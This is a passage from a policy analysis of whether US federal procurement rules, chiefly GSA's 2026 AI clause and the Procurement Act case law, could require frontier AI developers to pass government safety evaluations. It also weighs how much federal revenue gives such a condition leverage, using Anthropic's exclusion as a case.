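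The clause also requires "commercially reasonable means to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability" for the contracted use. Systems that work through intermediate steps, such as searching documents or using software tools, must make a summary of the recorded steps available to officials and keep an audit trail that officials can retrieve. According to MeriTalk, the summary covers what the system recorded and need not explain the model's internal reasoning. An official could learn from it which files an agent opened, but not necessarily why it opened them.

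The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". The reference to ideological content is left over from the administration's "unbiased AI" rules. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor fixed the performance problem. If the government terminates for cause, the contractor is liable for the cost of shutting the system down, up to 25 percent of the value of the affected order.

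### Comparison with frontier safety measures

Some of these terms resemble the safety measures that a statute or the example condition would impose. They differ most on testing before release and on internal deployment.

| Frontier safety measure | Nearest term in GSA's clause | What has no counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | The government may run automated assessments, including for "safety" | A duty to test, named capabilities, a pass mark, any role before release |
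| Published safety framework | Documents on testing methods, on request, tied to "unbiased AI principles" | Advance commitments on what to do if a test finds a dangerous capability |
| Protection of model weights | Secure storage of government data; deletion of weights fine-tuned on it | Protection of the main model against theft |
| Incident reports | 72-hour report if government data may be affected | Reports of harm to anyone else |
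| Outside audits | Subcontractors' attestations and existing security certifications | An auditor who checks the developer's safety promises |
| Limits on internal deployment | None; the clause exempts a contractor's internal systems | All of it |

The testing right is the most promising of these terms, since "safety" is a broad word and the government may add its own factors. An agency could ask CAISI to use it to test whether a purchased model could help someone make biological weapons. Developers commonly sell much the same model to agencies and to the public, so officials would also learn something about the public product. But the right is optional, and it begins only once there is a contract. If the model did badly, the agency could stop using it, but the developer could keep selling it to everyone else.

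Many of the clause's security requirements may incidentally improve safety. A FedRAMP service has to meet federal security standards, so a developer that runs its model on one to protect an agency's files may also make the weights on those servers harder to steal. This does not protect copies on the research systems where the developer trains and tests new models.

These gaps follow from the purpose of the clause. In its June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA asked for comments on "basic safeguarding of data". Each of the main duties in the clause relates to something a buyer can reasonably worry about: its own files, its staff's reliance on wrong answers, or the cost of changing suppliers. The people a dangerous model might hurt are mostly not parties to the contract. A hospital that suffers an AI-assisted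 cyberattack has no government data in the model and no rights under GSA's terms, and an agency buying software to summarise case files has no special reason to consider the hospital when drafting those terms.

GSA chose the exemptions in the final clause and could have asked for more. But it made most of them after companies objected to terms that already applied only to government purchases. Palantir, a defence software company, had asked GSA to withdraw the rule altogether. Even after the changes, the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology trade group, said several parts of the final text could make it harder for companies to sell to the government. A condition covering every model a developer releases would probably meet stronger resistance, and the history of this clause suggests that officials would be under pressure to limit it to the product on sale.

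### Voluntary testing alongside the clause

CAISI's testing agreements are separate from the federal purchasing system. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic became the first developers to agree to give the office, then called the US AI Safety Institute, access to major new models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined later.

These agreements come closer to the example condition than anything in GSA's clause, because officials can examine a model before its public release even if the government isn't buying it. But officials can't block the release. CAISI can tell a developer what it has found, and the developer can then fix the problem, delay the release or go ahead. A developer could also stop cooperating without losing its eligibility for federal contracts.

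President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second voluntary arrangement, aimed at cyber risk. Once the director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, designates a covered frontier model, its developer may give the government 30 days of early access. Officials can use that time to learn what the model can do and prepare defences before attackers can access it.

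An outsider can estimate whether a company meets ARI's spending and revenue thresholds, but coverage under the order depends on an official's judgment about one model, and the evidence for that judgment may be secret. The director needs to know what a model can do before designating it, and often only the developer knows. A capable model might be identified quickly if its developer already shares models with CAISI, but it could go unnoticed until release if the developer shares nothing. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was ordinary at hacking would not meet the order's definition.

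The order set an August deadline for these arrangements, but none of the instruments that followed has made them compulsory. The clause GSA issued in September did not make early access a condition of sale. The main effect visible to outsiders was the reported halt to CAISI's published assessments, which may have been temporary. While it lasted, neither a developer's private customers nor agency officials without access to the unpublished results could use CAISI's findings to choose a safer supplier.

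The most recent addition is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September, the day after GSA issued its clause. The Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Legal 500 notes that an executive order of the same date replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so later federal documents may use the new term for the same systems.

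The accord does more than restate existing practice because it includes measures that GSA's clause lacks, such as an external auditor. The auditor's value depends on what it may inspect, to whom it reports, and whether a bad report has consequences for the company. The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it morally binding. Its signatories also differ from the companies with CAISI agreements. Microsoft had a testing agreement by May but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies with agreements in May.

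### What would have to change

A frontier developer can currently win a GSA contract for a language model without letting the government examine the model before release. If the developer does let CAISI examine it and the result is poor, the developer can still win the contract unless the individual agency has set its own test. Under the example condition, the developer would need a pass for that model and for its other new models.

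Amending the GSA clause could close only part of that gap. GSA could require the model on offer to have completed a CAISI evaluation, and could do so by another class deviation, the same quick method it used in September. That would be a real safety condition, but it would cover only the product for sale. To go further, GSA would have to abandon the design of the present clause, which applies when government data enters a model and exempts a contractor's internal systems. The example condition depends on who the developer is and what it has released, so it belongs in the solicitation as a minimum eligibility requirement, with a clause to cover later models.

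Such a requirement would also have to apply outside GSA, or a developer that failed to meet it could sell to the Pentagon instead. This suggests putting the requirement in the FAR itself, probably starting with a presidential order or an OMB memorandum, and issuing separate instructions for agreements that the FAR does not cover. The June order would need amending or replacing, because it treats early access as voluntary and limits it to cyber capabilities.

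CAISI's role would change most. It or another office would have to publish the missing pass mark, decide who has met it, and give contracting officers an answer they can rely on when a bidder protests.

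## Who may impose the condition and how easily it is undone

A single agency can require a test of the model it is buying, but a condition on every agency's contracts needs the authority of Congress or the president. Without a new statute, the president would most likely rely on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, often called the Procurement Act.

Congress passed the Act, which created GSA, to bring order to a wasteful supply system. The Act's stated aim is an "economical and efficient system" of purchasing. The president may issue the policies and directives he considers necessary to carry it out, provided they are consistent with the rest of the Act. Whether he could impose the example condition therefore depends on how broadly judges interpret "economical" and "efficient."

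### The link between a condition and the government's costs

The broadest reading that still carries weight comes from *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. Kahn* (1979), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to executive action. In November 1978 President Carter ordered officials to set voluntary anti-inflation standards for the whole economy, which asked companies to slow their price increases and hold pay rises to 7 percent a year. But companies with federal contracts above $5 million had to certify that they were following the standards. An agency could end the contract of a company that broke them and bar it from later work.

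The Justice Department's *Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949* (1978) had advised before the order that the president had this power. Labour unions sued and a district judge blocked the programme, but the appeals court reversed him by six votes to three. Chief Judge Wright wrote that an order under the Act needs a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency, and he found that link in the prices the government pays. Contractors that held down their prices would charge agencies less, and the government would save more later if inflation slowed across the economy. Agencies would have to reject some low bidders for breaking the standards, but the president could reasonably expect the savings to outweigh the extra cost.

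Wright also rejected the complaint that the condition was a regulation in disguise. He reasoned that nobody has a right to a government contract, so a company that dislikes the terms can decline the business. That answer is most convincing for companies that earn little from federal sales, but purchasing conditions also have the least influence over those companies.

The majority warned that it was not writing the president "a blank check", and two of its six judges wrote separately to stress how narrow the ruling was. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that the Act confined officials to matters such as the price and quality of goods and their suitability for government use, and that an order meant to fight inflation across the nation was not about purchasing at all.

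### Where later courts drew limits

President Clinton tested the power in the 1990s by barring federal contracts with employers that hired permanent replacements for lawful strikers. The D.C. Circuit struck the order down in *Chamber of Commerce of the United States v. Reich* (1996) because the order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, which governs strikes and collective bargaining. The government then argued that the Procurement Act prevails over other laws. In a second opinion that May, the court called this reading "quite far-fetched", since it would free the president from every other statute whenever he could describe an order as purchasing policy.

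The second opinion also distinguished regulatory action from proprietary action, which is what an owner or customer does to get its own work done. A public authority may insist on a labour agreement for a harbour clean-up it is paying for. A general rule meant to shift the balance between unions and employers is regulation, even if the government enforces it only through contracts. Carter's order had survived because it applied to all contractors and affected collective bargaining only incidentally.

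President Biden's September 2021 order on COVID-19 went further into contractors' affairs. It required vaccination for employees who worked on a federal contract and for those who shared a workplace with them. Suits against it "succeeded almost universally", according to a 2022 summary on vLex. In *State of Georgia v. President of the United States* (2022), the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Georgia, Alabama and Florida, found that the states challenging the mandate would probably win. Its main reason, quoted in Schwabe's *Eleventh Circuit Declares Federal Contractor COVID-19 Mandate Beyond President’s Authority*, was that agencies' "bare authority to set contract specifications and terms" did not show that Congress had granted a general power to mandate vaccination. JD Supra reports that the court also rejected the government's claim that the Act permits anything that enhances efficiency.

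The Fifth and Sixth Circuits likewise ruled against the mandate in December 2022 and January 2023, but the Ninth Circuit upheld it in April 2023. Biden withdrew the mandate the following month, the Ninth Circuit vacated its ruling as moot, and the Supreme Court never settled the disagreement.

The minimum-wage cases left the law no clearer. In 2021 Biden ordered that people working on or in connection with federal contracts earn at least $15 an hour. The Tenth Circuit accepted the order in *Bradford v. Department of Labor* in April 2024, along with the reasoning that better-paid workers are more productive and leave less often. That November the Ninth Circuit rejected it in *Nebraska v. Su*, holding that the Act's purpose of economy and efficiency does not itself give the president power. The Fifth Circuit upheld the order in *Texas v. Trump* in February 2025, and President Trump revoked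 it a month later. The Fifth Circuit had earlier rejected the vaccine mandate, which the Ninth had allowed.

Two later disputes matter for an AI condition. In January 2025 the Court of Federal Claims, which hears bid protests, ruled for construction firms that had challenged solicitations requiring project labour agreements. The judge relied on procurement competition law, which lets an agency restrict bidding only as far as its needs require or a law authorises. In March 2025 the Fourth Circuit allowed the government, while litigation continued, to enforce an order requiring contractors to certify that they run no unlawful diversity programmes. On its face, the order demanded only what anti-discrimination law already required. Officials could not defend the example condition in the same way, because no federal law requires a frontier developer to pass a safety evaluation.

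Lawyers now interpret the power more cautiously. *Navigating a New Judicial Landscape*, a newsletter from the law firm Wiley, describes "a surge in judicial scrutiny" of orders under the Act. The Regulatory Review's *A Fresh Look at the President’s Procurement Power* (2024) notes that courts have become more sceptical but still calls rules for contractors a broad and important tool.

### The product and the firm

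Much of the disagreement concerns how far a condition reaches beyond the sale. A product-level condition governs what the government buys or how the contractor carries out the work, such as a requirement that a model sold to an agency resist hacking. A firm-level condition governs the company's conduct elsewhere, such as a requirement that the seller test its consumer chatbot.

Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, similarly distinguishes governance from control. Governance covers the buyer's data, its access to testing and its ability to leave, whereas control means dictating how a company builds and runs its product. She approved of the requirement in GSA's March draft for data in open formats, because it protects an agency's ability to leave. She objected to the draft's ban on proprietary technology that makes a customer dependent on the supplier,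 because the ban dictates how the supplier designs its system.

Product-level conditions are safer than firm-level ones, but the distinction does not settle every case. The minimum-wage order applied to work on or connected with federal contracts, yet it lost in the Ninth Circuit. Carter's standards covered a company's prices and wages generally and survived, as did the orders against racial discrimination by contractors. In 1971 the Third Circuit upheld one programme under those orders, partly on the ground that excluding minority workers from the labour pool would raise the government's costs and delay its projects. In *Reich* the D.C. Circuit noted that Congress had for years funded the programme's implementation. A firm-level condition has the best chance when its defenders can show that the company's conduct directly affects the government's costs, or that Congress has approved the condition.

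### The example condition in court

An agency has fairly strong legal grounds for requiring an evaluation of the model on offer, because competition law recognises needs such as knowing whether software will behave safely in the agency's own offices. Tillipman identifies a remaining obstacle in the FAR, which generally steers agencies towards customary commercial terms when they buy commercial products. An agency needs a statutory requirement or an approved waiver to depart from those terms. A mandatory government evaluation is not yet a customary commercial term, so an agency would probably need the waiver.

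The part about other models is much harder to defend. The best defence starts with the government's own losses. If a consumer model helps criminals break into federal networks, taxpayers pay for the repairs even though no agency bought the model. The court in *Kahn* accepted a saving at least as indirect when it counted the benefit of lower inflation across the economy. A developer also tends to build its government and consumer products from the same underlying model, with the same staff and security, so a failure in one may reveal something about the other. A company that objects may also decline the contracts and release what it likes.

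The opposing argument is that this reasoning has no limit. A carmaker that sells vans to the Post Office could have to submit every new car for approval, since crashes cost federal health programmes money. Carter's condition was meant to hold down prices the government pays, while the example condition is meant to prevent accidents that may never happen and whose cost nobody can estimate well. Carter also had more support from Congress, which had authorised the council that set his standards and had extended it two months before the ruling, knowing how he was using it. Congress has passed no such legislation for a government test of frontier models. A challenger could also cite the disclaimer of licensing powers in Trump's June order.

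The opposing argument looks stronger at present, at least for a model that shares nothing important with anything the government buys. Since 2022, four appeals courts have rejected firm-wide or contract-wide labour conditions on reasoning that would apply here, and a judge who followed them would ask where Congress gave the president control over public releases. *Reich* is less of a threat, because no federal frontier AI statute exists for the condition to contradict. But a judge who followed *Kahn* could uphold the condition, so neither outcome can be predicted with confidence.

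The president could improve the condition's odds of surviving a court challenge by limiting it to models that share weights or essential software with a product sold to agencies, and by publishing an estimate of what attacks on federal systems cost. He could also copy Carter's waivers, which covered goods essential to national security with no other feasible source and contractors whose survival was at risk. Officials would do better to rely on a list of passed models kept by CAISI than to ask each developer for a certification, because GSA's regulations bar the agency from requiring one unless 41 U.S.C. 1304 allows it. A narrower condition would achieve less, however, since a developer could leave a separate consumer model untested.

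The Eleventh Circuit narrowed a nationwide injunction against the vaccine mandate to the parties that had sued, but it still barred agencies from considering the mandate in any award for which one of those parties was bidding. With only a handful of frontier developers in the market, a similar order won by just one of them could suspend the example condition for most large AI purchases.

The Constitution separately limits the use of contracts to retaliate against a company, and federal labour law has blocked some conditions that states imposed as buyers.

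### Speed and durability

The president can sign an order in a day, but contracts take longer to change. Carter signed his order on 1 November 1978, officials announced the standards on 21 December, and the White House purchasing office told agencies how to apply them on 4 January 1979. The certification applied to contracts signed after 15 February, three and a half months after the order. OMB often follows an order with a memorandum, as it did in December 2025 for the administration's July 2025 order on "unbiased" AI. The memorandum instructs agencies, and its terms bind companies only once an agency puts them in a contract.

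A class deviation can move faster. Koses (2026), in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, told GSA staff that they could use new text immediately and had to begin by a stated date. A deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. But it covers only one agency's contracts, and the agency must still follow executive orders. GSA dropped most of the language on "unbiased AI principles" from its clause but was limited in how much it could remove, Tillipman told FedScoop in *‘Hallelujah’*, because an executive order still requires agencies to buy models that follow those principles.

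The government normally has to publish a proposal and take comments both to make a formal rule and to repeal it, which should make the rule harder to undo. But an agency can stop applying parts of a rule long before it finishes replacing them. During the FAR overhaul, for example, Koses directed GSA's staff in a memorandum to follow the deviation text "instead of" the codified regulation. A statute is better protected, because an agency cannot use a deviation to set aside a duty imposed by Congress.

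| Instrument | Who issues it | Time to take effect | How it ends | Weakness for the example condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class deviation | One agency | Days or weeks once the text is ready | The agency rescinds it | Covers one agency; weak basis for firm-level terms |
| Executive order | President | A day to sign, months to reach contracts | Any later president revokes it | Needs the disputed link to economy and efficiency |
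| OMB memorandum | OMB | Months, then further time in each agency | OMB replaces it | Binds agencies only; rests on powers granted elsewhere |
| Formal rule | FAR Council or an agency | Often a year or more | A new rule, though deviations can displace it sooner | Open to the same challenge to authority |
| Statute | Congress and the president | Years, with no guarantee | Repeal, expiry or a court ruling | The votes to pass it |

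Signed contracts change more slowly than the rules behind them. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR)* notes that the contract, not the FAR, binds the contractor. If a new administration withdrew the example condition, a clause already in a developer's contract would normally stay until the parties changed it. The same principle makes it slower to add a new condition to existing contracts. Under Koses's memorandum, a contracting officer may add a changed GSA clause to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the contractor gets something in return.

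### From the March draft to October

GSA's clause for language models shows how long the quick route takes when industry pushes back.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 March | GSA publishes a draft for its Federal Supply Schedule contracts, with comments due on 20 March |
| 19 March | GSA extends the deadline to 3 April and drops the clause from the next Schedule update |
| 17 June | GSA publishes a revised draft in the Federal Register |
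| 14 July | GSA holds a public listening session |
| 3 August | Second comment period closes |
| 28 September | GSA issues the final clause as a class deviation, available for immediate use |
| 19 October | Use of the clause becomes mandatory in new GSA solicitations |

*GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) gives the March dates, and Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) gives the summer dates. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) explains that the first comment period was to last two weeks because GSA used its process for updating Schedule contracts, not the one for regulations. The whole process took seven and a half months, and the deviation itself took up the last three weeks.

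Some accounts overstate the clause's legal status. Despite its title, Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes a deviation, not a final rule. The June publication was an advance notice, according to BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001*, and formal rulemaking has not yet begun.

### How easily policies have ended

Executive Order 11246, which President Johnson signed in September 1965, barred federal contractors from discriminating in employment and required them to take affirmative action. It survived court challenges and nine later presidents until Trump revoked it on 21 January 2025, his second day back in office. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a statute that bans discrimination by employers generally, remained in force.

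The Biden administration's OMB issued its memorandum on buying AI responsibly, M-24-18, in September 2024. The Trump administration's OMB replaced it with M-25-22 in April 2025, before the first memorandum could have shaped many contracts. The replacement kept some protections for agencies' data and against dependence on one supplier, but put more weight on buying quickly and buying American.

A developer that concludes from this record that a condition will last two years may delay a release or negotiate for waivers, and is less likely to build a permanent testing team. This matters most for the example condition, because the developer would have to prepare for an evaluation months before finishing a model.

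Easy revision also has an advantage, since frontier models change faster than statutes do. Officials using a deviation could add a new cyber test within weeks, or remove one that every model now passes.

An agency that can easily update a safety test can also weaken it under industry pressure of the kind that narrowed GSA's clause. To limit this risk, Congress could set in statute the duty to undergo evaluation, who owes it and the consequences of failing, and leave the test methods and thresholds to officials who must publish each change. A president could divide the rules the same way in an executive order, with CAISI updating the tests, but a successor could revoke the whole arrangement in a day.

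## How much federal money is at stake for frontier developers

A developer that expects a safety condition to last still has to decide whether federal business is worth the trouble of meeting it. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the value of that business, because public records list contracts, and agencies get much of their AI through other companies' contracts.

### What the spending counts include

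USAspending, the government's public database of awards, lists each contract under the company that holds it. The military has used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, on classified networks through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to Tillipman. Any money the Pentagon spent that way would go to Palantir first, and Anthropic's share would depend on its private agreement with Palantir. Spending on models is also hard to see within cloud contracts. If an agency buys $50 million of cloud services and uses $1 million of it to run a language model, the database shows a $50 million cloud contract. Agencies also keep most classified purchases out of the public data.

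Totals also disagree because some count the money agencies have committed and others count the most they could spend. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2024), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives both figures. Between August 2022 and August 2023, the potential value of federal AI contracts rose from about $355 million to about $4.6 billion. The money committed rose only from $261 million to $675 million, about 15% of the potential value at the later date. Both figures cover AI suppliers of every kind and predate the frontier developers' main federal contracts, so they don't show what OpenAI or Google earns from agencies today.

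The firmest figure comes from Anthropic, which sold shares to the public in November 2026. It said in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion, so if the share refers to that year, agencies paid the company less than $46 million. The prospectus is more trustworthy than a press estimate because a company can be sued over a false statement in one. The share may still understate federal demand, because it could leave out Claude sold through Palantir or a cloud platform.

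### Contract values by developer

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement of July 2025 was to run for two years with a ceiling of $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. The ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay, and it doesn't have to spend anything close to that amount. When the Defense Department signed OpenAI's agreement, announced in June 2025, it committed just under $2 million, about 1 percent of the ceiling.

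Civilian agencies have paid even less. In August 2025 GSA arranged for them to get AI tools from OpenAI and Anthropic for $1 each under OneGov, its programme for negotiating with suppliers for the whole government. Google and xAI soon made similar offers at 47 and 42 cents. Edwards (2025) worries in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement* that agencies will come to depend on OpenAI and Anthropic.

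A developer that sells at these prices has almost no civilian revenue for the government to withhold. Triple damages under the False Claims Act would also be small on a one-dollar purchase, although the Act adds a penalty for each false claim. The offers make commercial sense if the companies expect agencies to pay full price later, or if officials who get used to a chatbot will ask for it again. A developer that fails a condition could therefore lose mostly future sales, which have no contract value yet.

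### The ratio to revenue

A two-year agreement worth at most $200 million averages at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's run rate, its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, was roughly $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion by late May, according to Particle News. The agreement could have supplied about 0.7 percent of revenue in February and 0.2 percent in May. By the end of October the run rate was about $81 billion, up from $71 billion a month before, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, which draws on the company's disclosures.

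Run rates overstate what a fast-growing company has earned because they treat its best recent weeks as a whole year. Booked revenue is a better guide. Anthropic booked $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At that rate, it would book $67.8 billion in a year.

| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $100 million a year as a share | Reliability |
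|---|---|---|---|
| Booked, 2025 | $4.59 billion | 2.2% | High: full-year figure from the prospectus |
| Run rate, February 2026 | $14 billion | 0.7% | Moderate: company figure, reported second-hand |
| Run rate, May 2026 | $47 billion | 0.2% | Moderate: company figure, reported second-hand |
| Booked, third quarter of 2026, scaled to a year | $67.8 billion | 0.15% | High for the quarter; the scaling assumes no growth |
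| Run rate, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% | Fairly high: disclosed in the share offer, but one month's pace |

The denominator could change depending on how Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners. Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, a piece for investors, cites analysis suggesting that Anthropic has counted some of these sales at the full price the customer pays, while its peers count only what they keep. If half of Anthropic's revenue came through partners and the partners kept a fifth of it, its revenue would be a tenth lower on its peers' method, and 0.12 percent would become about 0.14 percent.

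For a smaller company with revenue at ARI's threshold of $500 million a year, $100 million would be a fifth of the total. A purchasing condition has the most influence on developers that have only just crossed that threshold, and less on the companies with the most capable models, which tend to have the most private customers.

### When a contract is worth a delay

A developer that cares only about profit will accept a purchasing condition if compliance and delay would cost less than the profit it would lose by refusing. That lost profit includes profit on federal sales and on knock-on business, meaning any other business it would lose along with them, such as sales to federal contractors and future government orders.

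In an example with invented figures, a developer has finished a model that should add $10 billion a year to its revenue, and the government holds the release for 30 days. The hold defers about $0.8 billion of revenue, eight times what $100 million a year in federal sales would bring in. If the developer earns the same margin on all its sales, it will accept the hold only if it expects that refusing would also lose it at least $720 million a year in other business. If only the federal sales were at risk, they would justify a delay of less than four days.

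A month's delay would probably cost the developer less than $0.8 billion, because customers who wait will still buy the model. The developer loses revenue for good only if customers switch to a rival or if the model becomes obsolete on the same date despite its later release. Frontier models often have a short life, so some of the loss would be permanent. Officials can also test a model while the developer is still running its own checks. A model that passes might then lose no time, and the main cost would be the risk of failing. If one release in ten failed and took 90 days to repair, the average delay would be nine days. That would defer about $0.25 billion in revenue, which is still more than the federal contract is worth.

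A developer that releases several models a year would face the risk each time. The rule therefore predicts that a large developer will readily accept a test that runs alongside its own, but will resist giving the government power to refuse a release unless the developer has more than direct sales to lose. Executives might also accept a delay because they think the testing is right, or give up profitable contracts on principle.

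### Anthropic's revenue after its exclusion

The closest thing to a natural experiment began on 27 February 2026, when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. President Trump also told every federal agency to stop using its products. The government wanted fewer restrictions on the model, the opposite of what a safety condition would require, but it threatened the same loss of business that a safety condition would.

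Anthropic sued on 9 March and told the court what it expected to lose. Krishna Rao, its chief financial officer, said that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk, and that the government's actions could cost the company "multiple billions" across the whole business, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. He also thought investors might lose confidence. The Defense Department estimate is more than the $100 million a year that the Pentagon agreement could have paid, which suggests that Anthropic expected most of its defence revenue to come from other sources, such as contractors that used its models.

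Outside predictions were gloomier. A 12 March commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the main danger was the effect on cloud companies, consultancies and defence contractors, and that Anthropic might not remain viable in the United States for much longer.

Anthropic's revenue then grew from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.56 billion in the second and $16.96 billion in the third. Investors put $65 billion into the company in May, and it raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The exclusion did not ruin the company or scare off investors.

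These results are weaker evidence about Rao's estimate of billions. If the exclusion cost Anthropic $3 billion in sales by the end of September, then without it the company would have booked about $36.3 billion over those nine months instead of about $33.3 billion. A loss of 8 percent would not be visible in the results of a company whose quarterly revenue more than tripled in six months, and nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have grown without the exclusion. Rao also had a reason to choose a high estimate, since he was asking a judge for quick relief.

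The exclusion was never complete. According to Fortune (2026), Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth allowed six months to phase Claude out of military systems, and the department said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. Hegseth had claimed that defence contractors must cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, but the company said the formal designation covered only work on defence contracts. A federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon over the summer, while the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation on 25 September (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). These limits and the conflicting rulings gave contractors good reason to wait before replacing a model their staff liked.

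Anthropic was already growing fast before the dispute. Its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, so it rose by more than half in about two months. Customers also wanted more computing than Anthropic could supply. A company with a queue of buyers can replace a defence contractor that leaves with the next customer, with little change in total revenue. The same exclusion could do much more harm to a developer with spare capacity.

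The dispute may even have won Anthropic customers. Tillipman reports that a boycott of OpenAI, which had made its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's designation, helped push Claude to the top of Apple's App Store. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to strong competition from OpenAI, disappointing Anthropic models and customers' objections to its data retention terms. He may be right, but a delayed effect of the exclusion would look much the same in the quarterly totals.

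The two companies' behaviour is at least as informative as the revenue. Anthropic kept its restrictions although its finance chief expected to lose billions, while OpenAI made a deal that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called "rushed". The threat of losing federal business swayed OpenAI but not Anthropic. A safety condition would be a different kind of demand, but purchasing officials should not assume that every developer will comply to keep the contract.

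### Business beyond the direct contract

Supporters of purchasing conditions can reply that direct sales understate what a developer stands to lose, because a developer excluded by the government also loses companies that want to keep the government's business. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026) reports that Figma, which makes design software, told investors in May 2026 that it had built AI features on Claude for products sold to federal agencies, and that a continued designation might harm its ability to sell to the government. A company in that position could switch to another model for all its customers, since maintaining two would cost more, and Anthropic would then lose private sales as well.

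Anthropic's largest exposure is through cloud platforms. Amazon and Google sell its models to their customers, and 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud partners, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). If selling to the government had required Amazon and Google to drop Claude everywhere, Anthropic could have lost nearly half its sales, a far stronger threat than losing a contract capped at $200 million. But the share was 47 percent in 2025, so the exclusion did not visibly shrink this channel. Google was also among the companies expected to invest in Anthropic's share offering. The partners apparently concluded that they could keep selling Claude to private customers.

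How much of this business a condition puts at risk depends on its drafting. Under the example condition, a contractor could still build a federal product on an ineligible developer's model, unless a flow-down clause also barred the model from subcontracts. With that clause, an untested developer would lose its sales tied to Figma's federal work, and perhaps its other sales to Figma too. A rule that required contractors to stop using the model in their private work would put even more business at risk, but would be harder to defend in court as a purchasing measure.

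A developer could also lose its access to classified work. Its employees need a government sponsor to get security clearances, and it has to run its models on networks that officials have approved. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, and a company that loses such a position may need many months to rebuild it. But this access mainly helps a company win more government work, so it adds to the value of federal sales without making private customers more likely to buy.

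The buyer can also become dependent on the product, which makes a threat to stop buying it less convincing. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that military commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was available. That dependence seems to have eased within months, judging by the Pentagon's figure of two-thirds in June. Officials with several approved suppliers could enforce a condition more credibly than officials with one.

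Reputation could matter more under the example condition than it did in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so a bank that heard about it learned little about whether Claude was a good product. A failed federal safety evaluation would give the bank a reason to doubt the model, at least if the failure concerned something like hacking. But this effect depends on the government publishing the result. If CAISI published its assessments of every developer, private buyers could react to them without any purchasing condition.

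Future demand is the strongest argument for greater leverage, but also the hardest to measure. The federal government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, according to the Government Accountability Office. If agencies eventually spent a tenth of that on frontier models, split equally among five developers, each would receive $2 billion a year. In the illustration above, that would justify 73 days of delay, compared with less than four days for $100 million. A developer planning for that market might accept a demanding condition now to keep access to it. Yet $2 billion would be about 2.5 percent of Anthropic's run rate in October 2026, and private demand would probably grow over the same years.

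Government action outside purchasing affected Anthropic much faster in the same year. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to be sure of complying. The company sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue against the order, according to Fortune (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Anthropic could lose its government contracts and still sell to everyone else, but under the export order it stopped selling both models even to private customers in the United States.

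## Which developers a condition reaches and how they can avoid it

The example condition affects only developers that want federal contracts, while an export order can stop a developer's sales even if the developer doesn't work for the government. The table below sorts the main developers by how their models reach federal users. Its last column uses the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would cover any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

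| Developer | Route to federal users | Example condition | Law with a computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
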